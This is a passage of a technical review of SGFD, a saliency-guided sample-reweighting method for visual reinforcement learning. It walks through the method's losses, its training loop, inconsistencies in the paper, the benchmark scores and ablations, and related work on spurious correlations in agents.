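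This model has only four parameters, and Chen and colleagues vary how often each context occurs rather than the sample weights or the correlation between two features. Weights would still have the same average effect as balanced sampling here. At $\rho=0.8$, multiplying the updates from the common context by 0.625 and those from the rare one by 2.5 gives the expected gradient of the balanced case. However, the weights must be applied early, because by the end of the simulated run the policy chooses action 2 in the rare context so seldom that most batches contain no example of it to reweight.

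## A reweighting algorithm for reinforcement learning, step by step

Saliency-Guided Features Decorrelation (SGFD) applies StableNet's sample weighting to agents that learn from images. Huang and colleagues kept StableNet's random cosines and weighting formula, but their weights multiply the loss of a policy instead of an image classifier, and their method focuses on correlations that involve a changed feature. They argue that this focus is necessary because the states in reinforcement learning form a sequence, which makes the correlations between features too strong to remove all at once. SVI also leaves some correlations in place, but they consider it unsuitable because it assumes that changed features are only weakly correlated with the rest. A task-relevant changed feature, such as limb length, may be strongly correlated with other features.

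### The critic and the actor

SGFD extends Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. SAC stores each step of the agent's experience in a replay buffer, as a state $s_t$, an action $a_t$, a reward $r_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$. It trains two kinds of network, the actor and the critic, on random batches from this buffer. The actor is the policy $\pi$. The critic, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy.

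*Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) gives the critic's loss as

$$J(Q)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma\bar V(s_{t+1})\big)^2\Big],\qquad \bar V(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\bar Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

The critic's estimate should thus equal the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which keeps the target from jumping with every update. The term $-\alpha\log\pi$ encourages exploration by adding a bonus for unpredictable actions, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the algorithm, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, which made learning much faster on hard tasks.

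The actor minimises

$$J_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)-Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the buffer. (The text by Huang and colleagues has "maximizing" here, but their pseudocode correctly minimises the loss.) In any one state, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. If two actions are worth 2 and 1, the actor should choose the better one 73% of the time at $\alpha=1$ and almost always at $\alpha=0.1$.

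The actions in the buffer come from earlier versions of the policy. Some algorithms correct for this with importance weights. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that SAC's policy update does not need them because the actor's loss uses new actions drawn from the current policy. SGFD uses weights for a different purpose, to decorrelate features.

### The training loop

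The agent trains in four environments in parallel. They differ either in the background image or in the robot's body, for example in the length of its torso. The program stores each step together with a label for its environment. One round of training then runs as follows:

1. The agent acts in the training environments, and the program adds the new steps to the buffer.
2. The program draws a batch of 128 labelled steps.
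3. An encoder compresses each image into 50 latent features.
4. A classifier learns to guess the environment from the latent features. It gets up to ten updates per round, each on a fresh batch, but none during the first 100,000 rounds or while its accuracy is above 90%.
5. The gradient of the classifier's output gives each latent feature a probability of being a changed one.
6. Ten steps of gradient descent adjust the 128 sample weights of the batch, with priority for pairs of features that have high probabilities.
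7. The critic and the actor learn from the batch, with the sample weights in the actor's loss.

The main settings are these:

| Component | Setting |
|---|---|
| Replay buffer | 1,000,000 steps |
| Input | 3 consecutive frames of 84 × 84 pixels |
| Encoder | 4 convolutional layers, then 50 latent features |
| Actor and critic | 2 layers each, 1,024 hidden units |
| Classifier | 2 layers, 128 hidden units |
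| Random cosines | 5 per latent feature |
| Learning of the sample weights | Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0001 |
| Learning of the policy | Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, actor updates every second round |

A new implementation should take the encoder's settings from the appendix text, which describes convolutional layers with 32 channels and a stride of 1 after the first layer. The paper's list of settings instead gives 3 channels and a stride of 4, but with that stride and no padding, the image would shrink to 2 × 2 pixels before the last layer, too small for its 3 × 3 filter.

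### How the encoder learns

SGFD trains its encoder with AMBS, a method from *Learning Generalizable Representations for Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Meta-learner of Behavioral Similarities* (Chen and Pan, 2022). AMBS treats two states as similar if they bring similar rewards and lead to similar next states.

AMBS computes two latent vectors for each image, $z^r$ for rewards and $z^d$ for dynamics. It pairs up states $i$ and $j$ from the batch and minimises

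$$(1-c)\Big(f_r(z^r_i,z^r_j)-|r_i-r_j|\Big)^2+c\,\Big(f_d(z^d_i,z^d_j)-W_2(\hat P_i,\hat P_j)\Big)^2 .$$

The small networks $f_r$ and $f_d$ estimate how different two states are. $\hat P_i$ is a normal distribution, learned to predict the next dynamics vector after state $i$, and the Wasserstein distance $W_2$ measures how far apart two such distributions are. The number $c$, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms, and AMBS learns it together with the critic.

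Two images of the same pose against different backgrounds have the same reward and future, so this loss does not train the encoder to distinguish them. Torso length affects how the robot moves, so the encoder has to keep it. Earlier methods required the distance between the latent vectors themselves to match the difference in behaviour. Chen and Pan instead use learned networks, $f_r$ and $f_d$, partly to let the vectors retain other information that the policy may need. Because these networks can ignore whatever has no bearing on similarity, the vectors can also retain traces of the background.

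Such traces remain in the latent features. SGFD's classifier uses only these features to identify the environment, and its accuracy rose above 90% in the tasks with varying backgrounds, compared with 25% for random guessing among four equally common environments.

AMBS produces two vectors of 50 features each, but Huang and colleagues list a single vector of 50. They may have used a single-vector variant, which Chen and Pan also tested and found weaker on two tasks.

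### From saliency to probabilities

Let $f$ be the classifier and $Z_i$ the $i$-th latent feature. Huang and colleagues define the saliency of the feature and its probability of being a changed one as

$$M_i=\frac{\partial f(\mathbf Z)}{\partial Z_i},\qquad p(Z_i)=\frac{e^{M_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{M_j}} .$$

The idea is that a feature whose value differs between environments helps the classifier to guess the environment, so its saliency should be large.

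The saliency as printed can be positive or negative, so two features that influence the classifier equally strongly can get very different probabilities. Suppose one feature has a saliency of 3.9, another has −3.9 and the remaining 48 have 0. The first gets a probability of about 50% and the second 0.02%, less than any of the features that have no influence. The sign is arbitrary, because an encoder could represent long limbs by low values as easily as by high ones. It also depends on which of the four environments the output refers to. The four predicted probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients with respect to any one feature add up to zero, and a feature that raises one probability must lower another. Using the absolute value of the gradient would avoid the problem, and the code may do so.

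The size of the gradient matters too. For one changed feature to reach a probability of 0.5 while the other 49 have zero saliency, its saliency must be $\ln 49$, or about 3.9. The encoder ends in a function that keeps every latent feature between −1 and 1. If $f$ is a predicted probability, it can change by at most 1 over this range, so its average slope is at most 0.5. A saliency of 0.5 gives the changed feature a probability of only 3.3%, compared with 2% for each of the others. The slope can be steeper in places, but it is close to zero wherever the classifier is confident. This limit does not apply if $f$ is the raw score from which the classifier computes its probabilities. Huang and colleagues do not specify which of the two $f$ is, or how they combine the saliencies of the 128 states.

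Saliency also measures how much this classifier relies on each feature, and the classifier may not use every feature that distinguishes the environments. If two latent features carry the same information about the background, the classifier may use just one. The other then gets a low priority, although the policy could still base its actions on it.

### More constraints than weights

The weights should minimise

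$$\sum_{i<j}p(Z_i)\,p(Z_j)\,\big\|\hat\Sigma_{Z_iZ_j;\mathbf w}\big\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\hat\Sigma_{Z_iZ_j;\mathbf w}$ is the weighted cross-covariance matrix from StableNet, printed with the same squared weight. Without the two probabilities, this would be StableNet's own objective.

Fifty latent features form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. With five cosines per feature, each pair has 25 covariances, so the matrices have 30,625 entries. Only 127 weights are free, because the 128 weights must add up to 128. Full decorrelation would require these 127 weights to satisfy 30,625 equations, which is generally impossible. Even without the cosines, there would be 1,225 equations to satisfy.

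Approximate decorrelation is somewhat easier than the count implies. Between −1 and 1, fewer than one in 500 of the random cosines completes a full cycle, so different cosines of the same feature often have similar shapes, and many of the equations nearly repeat each other. But some of the correlations in a batch of 128 are accidental. If all 50 features were independent, about 61 of the 1,225 pairs would still have a sample correlation above 0.17 or below −0.17, and the weights would adjust to these as well. StableNet reduces this problem by keeping a memory of earlier batches, but SGFD's pseudocode leaves this memory out.

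The priorities address this shortage of weights. If the method considered only the pairs that include one particular changed feature, it would have 49 covariances without the cosines, few enough for 127 weights. With the cosines it would have 1,225, which is still too many for an exact solution but far fewer than before.

### What the priorities favour

Suppose one changed feature has a probability of 0.5 and the other 49 features share the rest equally, with about 0.01 each. A pair that includes the changed feature then has a priority of 0.5 × 0.01, which is 49 times the priority of a pair of unchanged features (0.01 × 0.01). There are 49 pairs with the changed feature and 1,176 without it. The 49 pairs hold 67% of the total priority, compared with 4% if all pairs counted equally. With the weaker saliency of 0.5, they would hold 6%.

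With two changed features, the product favours the wrong pair. Huang and colleagues want to remove correlations between the changed features and the other features. If the two changed features have a probability of 0.25 each and the other 48 share the remaining 0.5, the priorities are as follows:

| Pair | Priority of one pair | Number of pairs | Share of total priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two changed features | 0.0625 | 1 | 14% |
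| One changed, one unchanged | 0.0026 | 96 | 57% |
| Two unchanged features | 0.0001 | 1,128 | 28% |

The pair of changed features counts 24 times as much as a pair of one changed and one unchanged feature. The target pairs still have the largest total share, but only because there are 96 of them.

This priority could do harm, because two changed features may be impossible to decorrelate. Suppose one environment has a robot with a long torso and long legs, and another has a robot with a short torso and short legs. As in the grasping data with empty rare cells, the two features become independent only when one environment loses all its weight. Gradient descent would lower the weights of whichever environment is rarer in the batch, and the policy would learn less about that robot. In SGFD's experiments, each robot keeps its configuration throughout an environment, so varying a second body part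 would create this problem.

Adding the two probabilities instead of multiplying them would reduce the factor of 24 to about 2. A pair with one changed feature of probability 0.5 would still count 25 times as much as a pair of unchanged features.

The product also has a possible advantage. An unchanged feature can help the classifier if it is correlated with the environment. For example, if a robot falls more often in front of one background, its posture is a clue to the environment. Background and posture might then both get high probabilities, and the product would prioritise the correlation that could mislead the policy. But this only works if the classifier uses posture, and it probably won't when the background already reveals the environment.

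### Ten steps on 128 weights

The algorithm resets the sample weights for every batch. Zhang and colleagues require StableNet's weights to be positive, but Huang and colleagues state only that the weights must add up to the batch size. A negative weight would train the actor to avoid the actions the critic scores highest, so an implementation should rule it out.

With the printed settings, the weights could hardly move. At a momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01, ten steps along a constant gradient change a weight by 0.41 times that gradient. The gradient is small because each state contributes only about 1/128 of every covariance. If every latent feature is either 1 or −1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.6, as in the grasping data, a weight that starts at 1 would move by about 0.02 at most, averaged over the random cosines. Removing the correlation in the grasping data requires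 weights of 0.625 and 2.5.

Yet the slides by Huang and colleagues show learned weights between 0.66 and 1.82. The implementation evidently differs from the printed description, perhaps in the loss scale or the starting weights. Anyone reproducing the method should check how far the weights move, because weights that stay near 1 would make the method almost the same as ordinary training.

The slides also illustrate the purpose of the weights with 20 states, ten from each of two environments with different backgrounds. The robot had fallen in four states from the first environment and two from the second. The weights of these fallen states add up to 3.34 in the first environment and 3.28 in the second, so a fall counts almost equally in both. The reweighting is mild, with an effective sample size of nearly 19 out of 20.

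### Weights in the actor but not in the critic

With the weights $w_k$, the actor's loss becomes

$$J_\pi=\sum_{k}w_k\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s_k)-Q(s_k,a)\big].$$

A state with a weight of 1.82 influences the update nearly three times as much as one with a weight of 0.66. Like any positive weights, these weights cannot change the best policy if the actor can choose its action separately in each state.

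The critic's loss, as printed, contains no weights, but the appendix text describes both the critic and the actor as learning from "the weighted data". This matters because the actor learns only the actions that the critic values highly. If the critic has learned from the grasping data to judge grips by height, it assigns the higher value to a gentle grip for a heavy object on a high shelf. The weight of 2.5 on this state then makes the actor learn the wrong grip more thoroughly. Correcting the error would require weighting the critic's squared errors too, and even then the weights might have little effect on a flexible critic trained for long enough.

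Whether the critic's loss is weighted also determines whether the weights can directly affect the encoder. In AMBS, Chen and Pan let gradients from the critic reach the encoder but block those from the actor. If SGFD does the same and leaves the critic unweighted, the weights can change how the actor uses the encoder's features but have no direct influence on which features the encoder learns. The slides by Huang and colleagues support this reading, since they list whether decorrelation can help train the encoder as future work. In StableNet, by contrast, the weighted loss also trains the encoder.

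### When reweighting starts

The text and the pseudocode also differ on when reweighting begins. In the text, SGFD reweights the samples once the classifier's accuracy is above 90%. In the pseudocode, the accuracy only determines whether the classifier gets more updates, and SGFD learns new sample weights in every round, including the first.

The classifier gets no training during the first 100,000 rounds, a tenth of the million-step training run. If the pseudocode is right, the priorities during this period come from a network with random parameters. Its gradients are probably small, so all the pairs would have similar priorities and SGFD would behave much like StableNet without a memory. If the text is right, early training uses no sample weights. An agent can form habits in this period that are slow to undo, as in the policy-gradient example with two contexts, so which version is used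 might affect the final policy. But weights based on an untrained encoder and classifier may do little to prevent such habits.

Both versions let the classifier resume training when its accuracy falls to 90% or below. This helps because the encoder keeps changing, so a classifier trained on earlier latent features may no longer fit the new ones.

### What the method requires

Unlike StableNet, SGFD requires a label for the environment each training state came from. These labels take no effort to get in a simulator, but someone who collects robot data over many months would have to decide what counts as one environment. After training, the agent uses only the encoder and the actor, so it no longer needs the labels.

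The training environments must also differ in the feature that will change later. If all four have the same lighting, the classifier cannot use lighting to tell them apart, so SGFD gives no special priority to lighting's correlations. The data must also include enough combinations of the changed feature with the other features for reweighting to balance them.

Finally, the changed feature must be observable, which Huang and colleagues name as a limitation. They stack three consecutive frames so that the input shows movement as well as position, but three frames may not reveal the mass of an object that the robot has yet to lift, and sample weights cannot make up for this. They suggest training another model to infer such hidden features from a small amount of data from the new environment. The policy would then need data from that environment to generalise to it.

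## Benchmark results of the reinforcement-learning algorithm

Huang and colleagues tested SGFD on five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems. A two-legged walker has to walk or run, a cheetah has to run, and a finger has to keep a hinged object spinning or turn it to a target position. The agent's score is the total reward in an episode, up to 1,000.

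Each agent trained for one million steps in four parallel environments and was then tested in a new environment without further training. In the background test, the four training environments had different images from Kinetics, a collection of videos of human actions, and the new environment had an image the agent had not seen.

In the other tests, the robot's body changes. Each task has ten body settings, such as different torso lengths. Huang and colleagues drew the values for the training environments from a uniform distribution between 1 and 5. For the interpolation test, they chose values between those of the training environments. For the extrapolation test, they used the tenth setting, which is farthest from the training range.

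### The baselines

The benchmarks compared SGFD with five other methods. AMBS, which also trains SGFD's encoder, learns how similar two states are in their rewards and futures. DBC, its predecessor, requires the distances between latent vectors to match these differences in behaviour. TED, an earlier method by Dunion and colleagues, confines changed features to a small part of the latent vector, so a change disturbs little of the learned behaviour. Domain randomisation trains an ordinary agent in varied environments and relies on that variety alone to generalise.

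The fifth method, SGQN, also uses saliency, but for pixels. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, compute the gradient of the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ with respect to each pixel and build a mask $M$ that is 1 for the pixels with the highest values and 0 for the rest. The critic's loss then gets an extra term,

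$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-Q(s\odot M,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $s\odot M$ is the image with the other pixels blacked out. The term penalises the critic if its estimate depends on them. A second task trains the encoder to predict the mask from a distorted copy of the image. SGFD instead takes its saliency from the environment classifier.

The benchmark is a poor fit for some of these methods. Bertoin and colleagues designed SGQN to ignore distracting backgrounds, not to adapt to a different body. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that TED needs some fine-tuning in a new environment to recover the best decisions, but the benchmark allows none. AMBS does not receive the environment labels that SGFD uses.

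### Scores

The table gives each method's total over the five tasks.

| Test | SGFD | AMBS | TED | SGQN | Domain randomisation | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New background | 3,929.5 | 3,734.9 | 3,700.0 | 3,379.7 | 3,091.7 | 3,040.3 |
| New robot, interpolation | 2,273.4 | 1,975.6 | 1,915.9 | 1,561.4 | 1,632.2 | 1,114.7 |
| New robot, extrapolation | 2,253.1 | 1,857.6 | 1,747.8 | 1,346.2 | 1,470.1 | 1,050.5 |

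(For TED's interpolation total, the paper has 1,910.6, but its scores on the five tasks add up to 1,915.9.)

AMBS has the highest total score of the baselines in every test. SGFD's total is higher than AMBS's by 5% with new backgrounds, 15% in interpolation and 21% in extrapolation. The ranking of the other methods also depends on the kind of test. As expected of a method designed to ignore changes, SGQN does better than domain randomisation when only the background changes, but worse when the robot changes.

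The results for single tasks are less clear-cut. The numbers after ± are standard deviations across training runs with different random seeds.

| Test | Task | SGFD | AMBS | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Walker, walk | 959.1 ± 26.3 | 926.7 ± 53.2 | 871.5 ± 60.6 (TED) |
| Background | Cheetah, run | 599.6 ± 47.2 | 517.7 ± 73.4 | 544.7 ± 22.9 (TED) |
| Background | Finger, spin | 965.7 ± 45.9 | 925.1 ± 50.5 | 943.3 ± 46.2 (SGQN) |
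| Background | Walker, run | 420.7 ± 39.2 | 398.7 ± 32.0 | 387.8 ± 27.1 (TED) |
| Background | Finger, turn | 984.3 ± 11.5 | 966.7 ± 37.0 | 971.3 ± 26.0 (SGQN) |
| Interpolation | Walker, walk | 549.4 ± 42.5 | 532.5 ± 81.7 | 471.9 ± 18.3 (TED) |
| Interpolation | Cheetah, run | 395.9 ± 35.2 | 298.6 ± 53.5 | 367.8 ± 42.2 (TED) |
| Interpolation | Finger, spin | 234.1 ± 11.9 | 161.3 ± 17.3 | 221.6 ± 21.5 (DBC) |
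| Interpolation | Walker, run | 170.3 ± 5.7 | 161.4 ± 6.7 | 160.3 ± 16.6 (domain randomisation) |
| Interpolation | Finger, turn | 923.7 ± 26.1 | 821.8 ± 52.3 | 786.6 ± 65.6 (SGQN) |
| Extrapolation | Walker, walk | 541.7 ± 65.4 | 467.5 ± 91.7 | 365.9 ± 17.7 (TED) |
| Extrapolation | Cheetah, run | 392.3 ± 32.1 | 270.2 ± 35.5 | 311.9 ± 52.7 (TED) |
| Extrapolation | Finger, spin | 231.8 ± 11.5 | 160.2 ± 17.6 | 221.4 ± 43.0 (DBC) |
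| Extrapolation | Walker, run | 170.0 ± 7.2 | 156.2 ± 7.5 | 156.9 ± 12.7 (domain randomisation) |
| Extrapolation | Finger, turn | 917.3 ± 22.6 | 803.5 ± 57.4 | 743.6 ± 58.3 (TED) |

With new backgrounds, SGFD's spread of scores overlaps with the best baseline's on all five tasks. Some of these tasks leave little room for improvement, as even domain randomisation scores 947 on turning the finger. The cheetah task alone accounts for 42% of SGFD's lead over AMBS. With new robots, the spreads overlap on every task except turning the finger.

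Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain SGFD's lead, even though the spreads overlap. SGFD has the highest average in all 15 rows, and an average over several runs is less uncertain than a single run. Assuming five seeds per task and independent runs, SGFD's lead over AMBS in total score is about 3.1 standard errors for backgrounds, 5.2 for interpolation and 6.4 for extrapolation. The number of seeds is five in the paper's main text and ten in its appendix, but ten would make these figures 1.4 times as large, so the discrepancy does not affect the conclusion.

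Variation between random seeds doesn't measure how well each method suited the benchmark or how much tuning it received. Huang and colleagues list detailed settings only for SGFD. Bertoin and colleagues found that SGQN beat the best earlier methods at generalising to distracting images in their own tests, which used a related benchmark from the same suite. In Huang and colleagues' tests, SGQN comes fourth with new backgrounds, and on the cheetah task it scores 333, slightly below domain randomisation. Differences between the benchmarks may explain the change in ranking, but a change this large is a reason to want a comparison by researchers who developed none of the methods.

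The size of SGFD's lead also depends on comparing it with AMBS. Against the best baseline on each task, the lead shrinks to 4%, 8% and 15%. That comparison is slightly unfair to SGFD, because choosing the highest of five averages favours baselines that scored well partly by chance.

### Inside and outside the training range

SGFD's total falls by 0.9% from interpolation to extrapolation, while the baselines' totals fall by 6 to 14%. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that SGFD learns how the changed feature affects the best action.

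The tenth setting is not hard on every task. On the finger-spinning task, SGFD loses 2.3 points, while AMBS loses 1.1, DBC 0.2 and SGQN 0.1, although none of these three methods reweights samples. More than half of the growth in SGFD's lead over AMBS comes from the walking task, where AMBS's scores vary most between runs. Plotting scores across the benchmark's existing settings beyond the training range would also show how performance changes with distance from that range, which a single extreme setting cannot.

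The tables contain only test scores, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. On the finger-spinning task, SGFD scores 966 against a new background but 234 with a new robot, and AMBS drops from 925 to 161. The policies may work on the training robots and fail on new ones, or a million steps may have been too few to learn the task on four different robots. The second explanation seems more likely here, since the scores are almost the same inside and outside the training range. If it is right, part of SGFD's advantage could be faster learning, which would raise test scores without narrowing the gap between training and test.

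### The ablations

Huang and colleagues tested versions of SGFD with parts removed. They used four tasks, two with new backgrounds and two with new robots, and report the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

Without the random cosines, the weights can remove only linear correlation. This version did better than an agent without decorrelation, but clearly worse than full SGFD. StableNet's ablations on images showed the same order.

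Without saliency, the method is roughly StableNet without a memory, and performance again dropped clearly. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop on the running walker to excessive reweighting, because the method may give some samples very low weights when it tries to remove every correlation from limited data. Applying the image-recognition method directly was therefore not enough. Their explanation is another sign that the code differs from the printed settings, because those settings would hardly change the weights.

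The comparison with no decorrelation is the best evidence that the weights themselves contribute to the scores. It is more direct than the comparison with AMBS, whose implementation may differ in other ways, such as the number of latent features. As with StableNet, no ablation assigned the learned weights to random states, so some of the benefit could come from the noise that changing weights add to training. But scores dropped when saliency was removed, which suggests that it matters which states get the large weights.

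### Correlations before and after reweighting

To check whether the weights remove correlations, Huang and colleagues used CausalWorld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and gave the agent physical state variables, such as object coordinates and joint angles, instead of images. In the picking task, a robot arm grasps an object, and the last of the ten variables is the object's mass, which differs between environments. They compared the correlations in the raw data, with weights that treat all pairs of variables equally, and with saliency-guided weights.

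The guided weights reduced the correlations between mass and the other variables much more than equal priorities did. The paper shows the correlations only as shades of colour, so the size of the reduction is hard to judge. In a second task, the arm pushes an object whose length, width and height change. The correlations between size and the other variables also fell, even though the product of the two probabilities favours pairs of the three sizes.

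These tests are easier than the image tasks in two ways. First, ten variables form only 45 pairs, of which nine include mass, compared with 1,225 pairs for 50 latent features. Equal priorities did poorly even with 45 pairs, which supports the case for having priorities. Second, mass has its own variable, which the classifier can single out. An encoder may spread mass over several latent features or mix it with others, which makes the gradient less reliable. The correlation coefficients measure only linear dependence, so they don't show whether the random cosines removed nonlinear dependence. The researchers also didn't report how well the arm performed with the weights.

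Another study extended the earlier example of 20 states to 300 states from the image tasks. The researchers sorted the states into groups of similar postures. One group made up 50% of the states in the first environment and 35.4% in the second. After reweighting, its share was about 42% in both. The researchers described a similar result for robots with different body lengths.

Shifting from 50% to 42% in the first environment requires an average weight of about 0.84 for these states, and shifting from 35.4% to 42% in the second requires about 1.19. If both environments supplied equally many states, the original correlation between background and posture was only about 0.15, compared with 0.6 between mass and height in the grasping example. Removing this correlation reduces the effective sample size by only about 2%, but a policy could gain little from a shortcut this weak, so removing it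 seems unlikely to raise scores noticeably. Stronger correlations may exist earlier in training or between other features. SGFD learns its weights in batches of 128, so weights for 300 states must come from several batches or from a separate calculation, and the paper doesn't specify which.

Huang and colleagues also computed the gradient of the policy's action with respect to each pixel. In the example images, the baselines' actions depend considerably on the background, while SGFD's depend more on the robot, including the parts of its body that change. This is consistent with the intended effect, but a few images are not enough to establish how often it occurs.

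### Are the gains due to decorrelation?

The benchmark results are not enough to answer this question because nobody set the strength of the correlations. Backgrounds and bodies differ between environments, and any correlation between them and posture or speed arises from what the agent happens to do in each one. StableNet's researchers varied the strength of the correlation in tests with handwritten digits, but SGFD has no comparable test. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026), which uses a penalty instead of sample weights, has such a test, in which irrelevant variables have a correlation of 0.9 with the goal during training and none at test.

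The theory also leaves open whether the weights help, because new backgrounds and longer torsos lie outside the support of the training data. If the weights do help a network this flexible, it is probably because training is short and the network is still far from its optimum. The scores of 421 out of 1,000 for the running walker and 600 for the cheetah are consistent with this.

The benchmark gives reasonable evidence that SGFD's weights raise test scores on these tasks after a million steps. The evidence that they do so by removing a particular spurious correlation is much weaker and comes from the ablations and a few illustrations.

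### Replications and later methods

Huang and colleagues presented SGFD in 2023 as a spotlight poster at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A brief literature search turned up no replication by another team and no later method that learns sample weights to decorrelate the features of an agent's states, though some may exist. Computing power should not be an obstacle to replication, since each run took 12 to 24 hours. Five seeds for each of the five background tasks and five robot tasks make 50 runs, or 600 to 1,200 hours of processor time if each run uses one graphics processor.

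The closest later work, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), studies a kind of reweighting that many agents already perform. Policy-gradient methods can scale each update by the return $Q(s,a)$ of the action taken, but more often they use the advantage, which is this return minus an average $V$ over comparable situations. *Breaking Habits* shows that the advantage can also counteract correlations that the agent's own behaviour creates.

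One example is a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. The agent starts near the key and receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the door with it. Once the agent has learned the task, it nearly always has the key when it arrives at the door. Its position therefore predicts whether it has the key, and the policy can ignore the key. If the agent starts at the door without the key, such a policy keeps trying to open the door.

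Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state that the policy uses, here the position. Suau proves that

$$A(s,a)=\big(1-P(s,a\mid\Phi(s))\big)\,\big(Q(s,a)-\tilde Q\big),$$

where $P$ is how often this state and action occur among all those that look the same to the policy, and $\tilde Q$ is the average return of the others. The first factor is small for common combinations and close to 1 for rare ones. For an agent that chooses the best action 90% of the time, moving towards the door with the key has a return of 1 but an advantage of only 0.006. The same move without the key has a return of 0 and an advantage of −0.994, so the rare case produces an update more than 150 times as large.

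Subtracting $V$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged, whereas reweighting samples to decorrelate features changes it. With unlimited data, the agent would therefore learn the same policy with or without subtracting $V$. The advantage helps because batches are small, and often every state near the door in a batch includes the key. Raw returns then strongly reinforce moving towards the door from that position.

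Suau compared agents trained on raw returns with agents trained on advantages in three small gridworlds, using ten seeds each. Both did well in training, but only the agents trained on advantages also did well when the test forced them off their usual route. In the corridor gridworld, this benefit disappeared when he normalised the advantages within each batch, as most implementations of PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm, do by default. Larger batches helped the agents trained on raw returns in two of the gridworlds but had little effect in the third. He draws no conclusions about more complex tasks.

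The theorem does not apply to SGFD's setting, because it requires returns that come at least partly from real experience, whereas the critic in SAC is a network trained on its own estimates. But Suau also observes that algorithms that learn from data collected by many versions of the policy are less prone to such correlations. SGFD's replay buffer holds steps from many stages of training, so the correlations its weights are meant to remove may already be weaker there than in an algorithm that uses only fresh data.

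*Explore-Go* (2024) changes which states the agent visits instead of how much weight each state gets. The agent trains on more of the states it can reach, so the background colour no longer correlates with the best action. In a demonstration, the policy generalised to colours it had never encountered. Unlike reweighting, this exploration can add feature combinations that are missing from the training data.

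Reweighting the states cannot remove some correlations. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) study an ant robot that learns to cross a maze from an expert's demonstrations. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass that a hidden wind disturbs. When the wind changes, so does the relation between the compass reading and the expert's action. State weights can change how often each reading occurs, but not which actions accompany it, so they cannot correct for the change in wind.

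Tagor and colleagues remove the compass from the learner's input instead. In the medium-sized maze, this raised the success rate of behaviour cloning from 0% to 77.9%, compared with 87.6% for the expert. The three other imitation algorithms they tested earned similar returns with and without the compass as long as the wind behaved as it had in the demonstrations, so an evaluation under those conditions would not have revealed the problem.

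## Control experiments in which the correlation is set by design

In some experiments, unlike in SGFD's benchmark, researchers built a known correlation into the training environments and then reversed or removed it at test. None of these experiments used sample weights to decorrelate features, but they measure the problem that such weights are meant to solve. They also show how rare the exceptions to a correlation can become before an agent stops learning from them, and how well other remedies work.

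### A body type correlated with its colour

Dunion and colleagues used four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Each episode randomly uses one of two versions of the robot or object, A or B. The versions differ slightly in length or joint position, so they need different actions. Version A is blue in 95% of its episodes and green in the rest, and version B has the reverse proportions, so version and colour have a correlation of 0.9. The density-ratio formula would give the usual combinations a weight of 0.53 and the unusual ones a weight of 10, for an effective sample size of 19% of the data.

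After training, the researchers either reversed the colours, so that version A was green 95% of the time, or made both colours equally likely for both versions. The returns below were measured at the switch, before any further learning, and averaged over five training runs. SVEA is a form of SAC that also trains its critic on altered copies of the images. DrQ also uses altered images. TED, which also appeared in SGFD's benchmark, and CMID, the researchers' new method, are each added to SVEA.

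| Task | Colours at test | SVEA | DrQ | SVEA with TED | SVEA with CMID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, swing up | Reversed | 233.1 | 201.2 | 577.0 | 746.0 |
| Cartpole, swing up | Independent | 371.5 | 521.6 | 667.4 | 878.8 |
| Walker, walk | Reversed | 460.8 | 417.3 | 542.7 | 793.5 |
| Walker, walk | Independent | 652.4 | 652.5 | 560.7 | 815.3 |
| Finger, spin | Reversed | 633.8 | 843.3 | 755.4 | 939.5 |
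| Finger, spin | Independent | 680.1 | 872.0 | 820.7 | 953.2 |
| Hopper, stand | Reversed | 686.3 | 531.8 | 623.5 | 826.0 |
| Hopper, stand | Independent | 526.8 | 531.6 | 643.3 | 816.1 |

CMID has the highest return in every row. Its returns are on average 77% higher than SVEA's, but the cartpole task raises this average, and the median increase is 52%. The hopper results are weak evidence because some of the baselines never learned the task properly and SVEA's returns varied widely between runs. SVEA also scored lower with independent colours than with reversed ones, which is the opposite of what a harmful correlation would cause.

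The correlation also made training harder. On the cartpole task, SVEA did poorly with all four combinations of version and colour, and worst with the two unusual ones. An agent needs to recognise the version by its shape to get a high return in every episode, but colour is an easier clue and is wrong in only 5% of episodes. SVEA's low test scores therefore reflect poor learning as well as poor generalisation.

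Dunion and colleagues also varied the strength of the correlation on the cartpole task. SVEA's returns after the reversal fell as the correlation grew. CMID's returns stayed high until the usual combinations made up 99% of the episodes, when they dropped but remained well above SVEA's. At 99%, the density-ratio weights would be about 0.5 for the usual combinations and 50 for the rare ones, and the effective sample size would be 4% of the data.

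### Why a plain independence penalty can fail

Many methods for separating features in an encoder's output penalise the mutual information between them,

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

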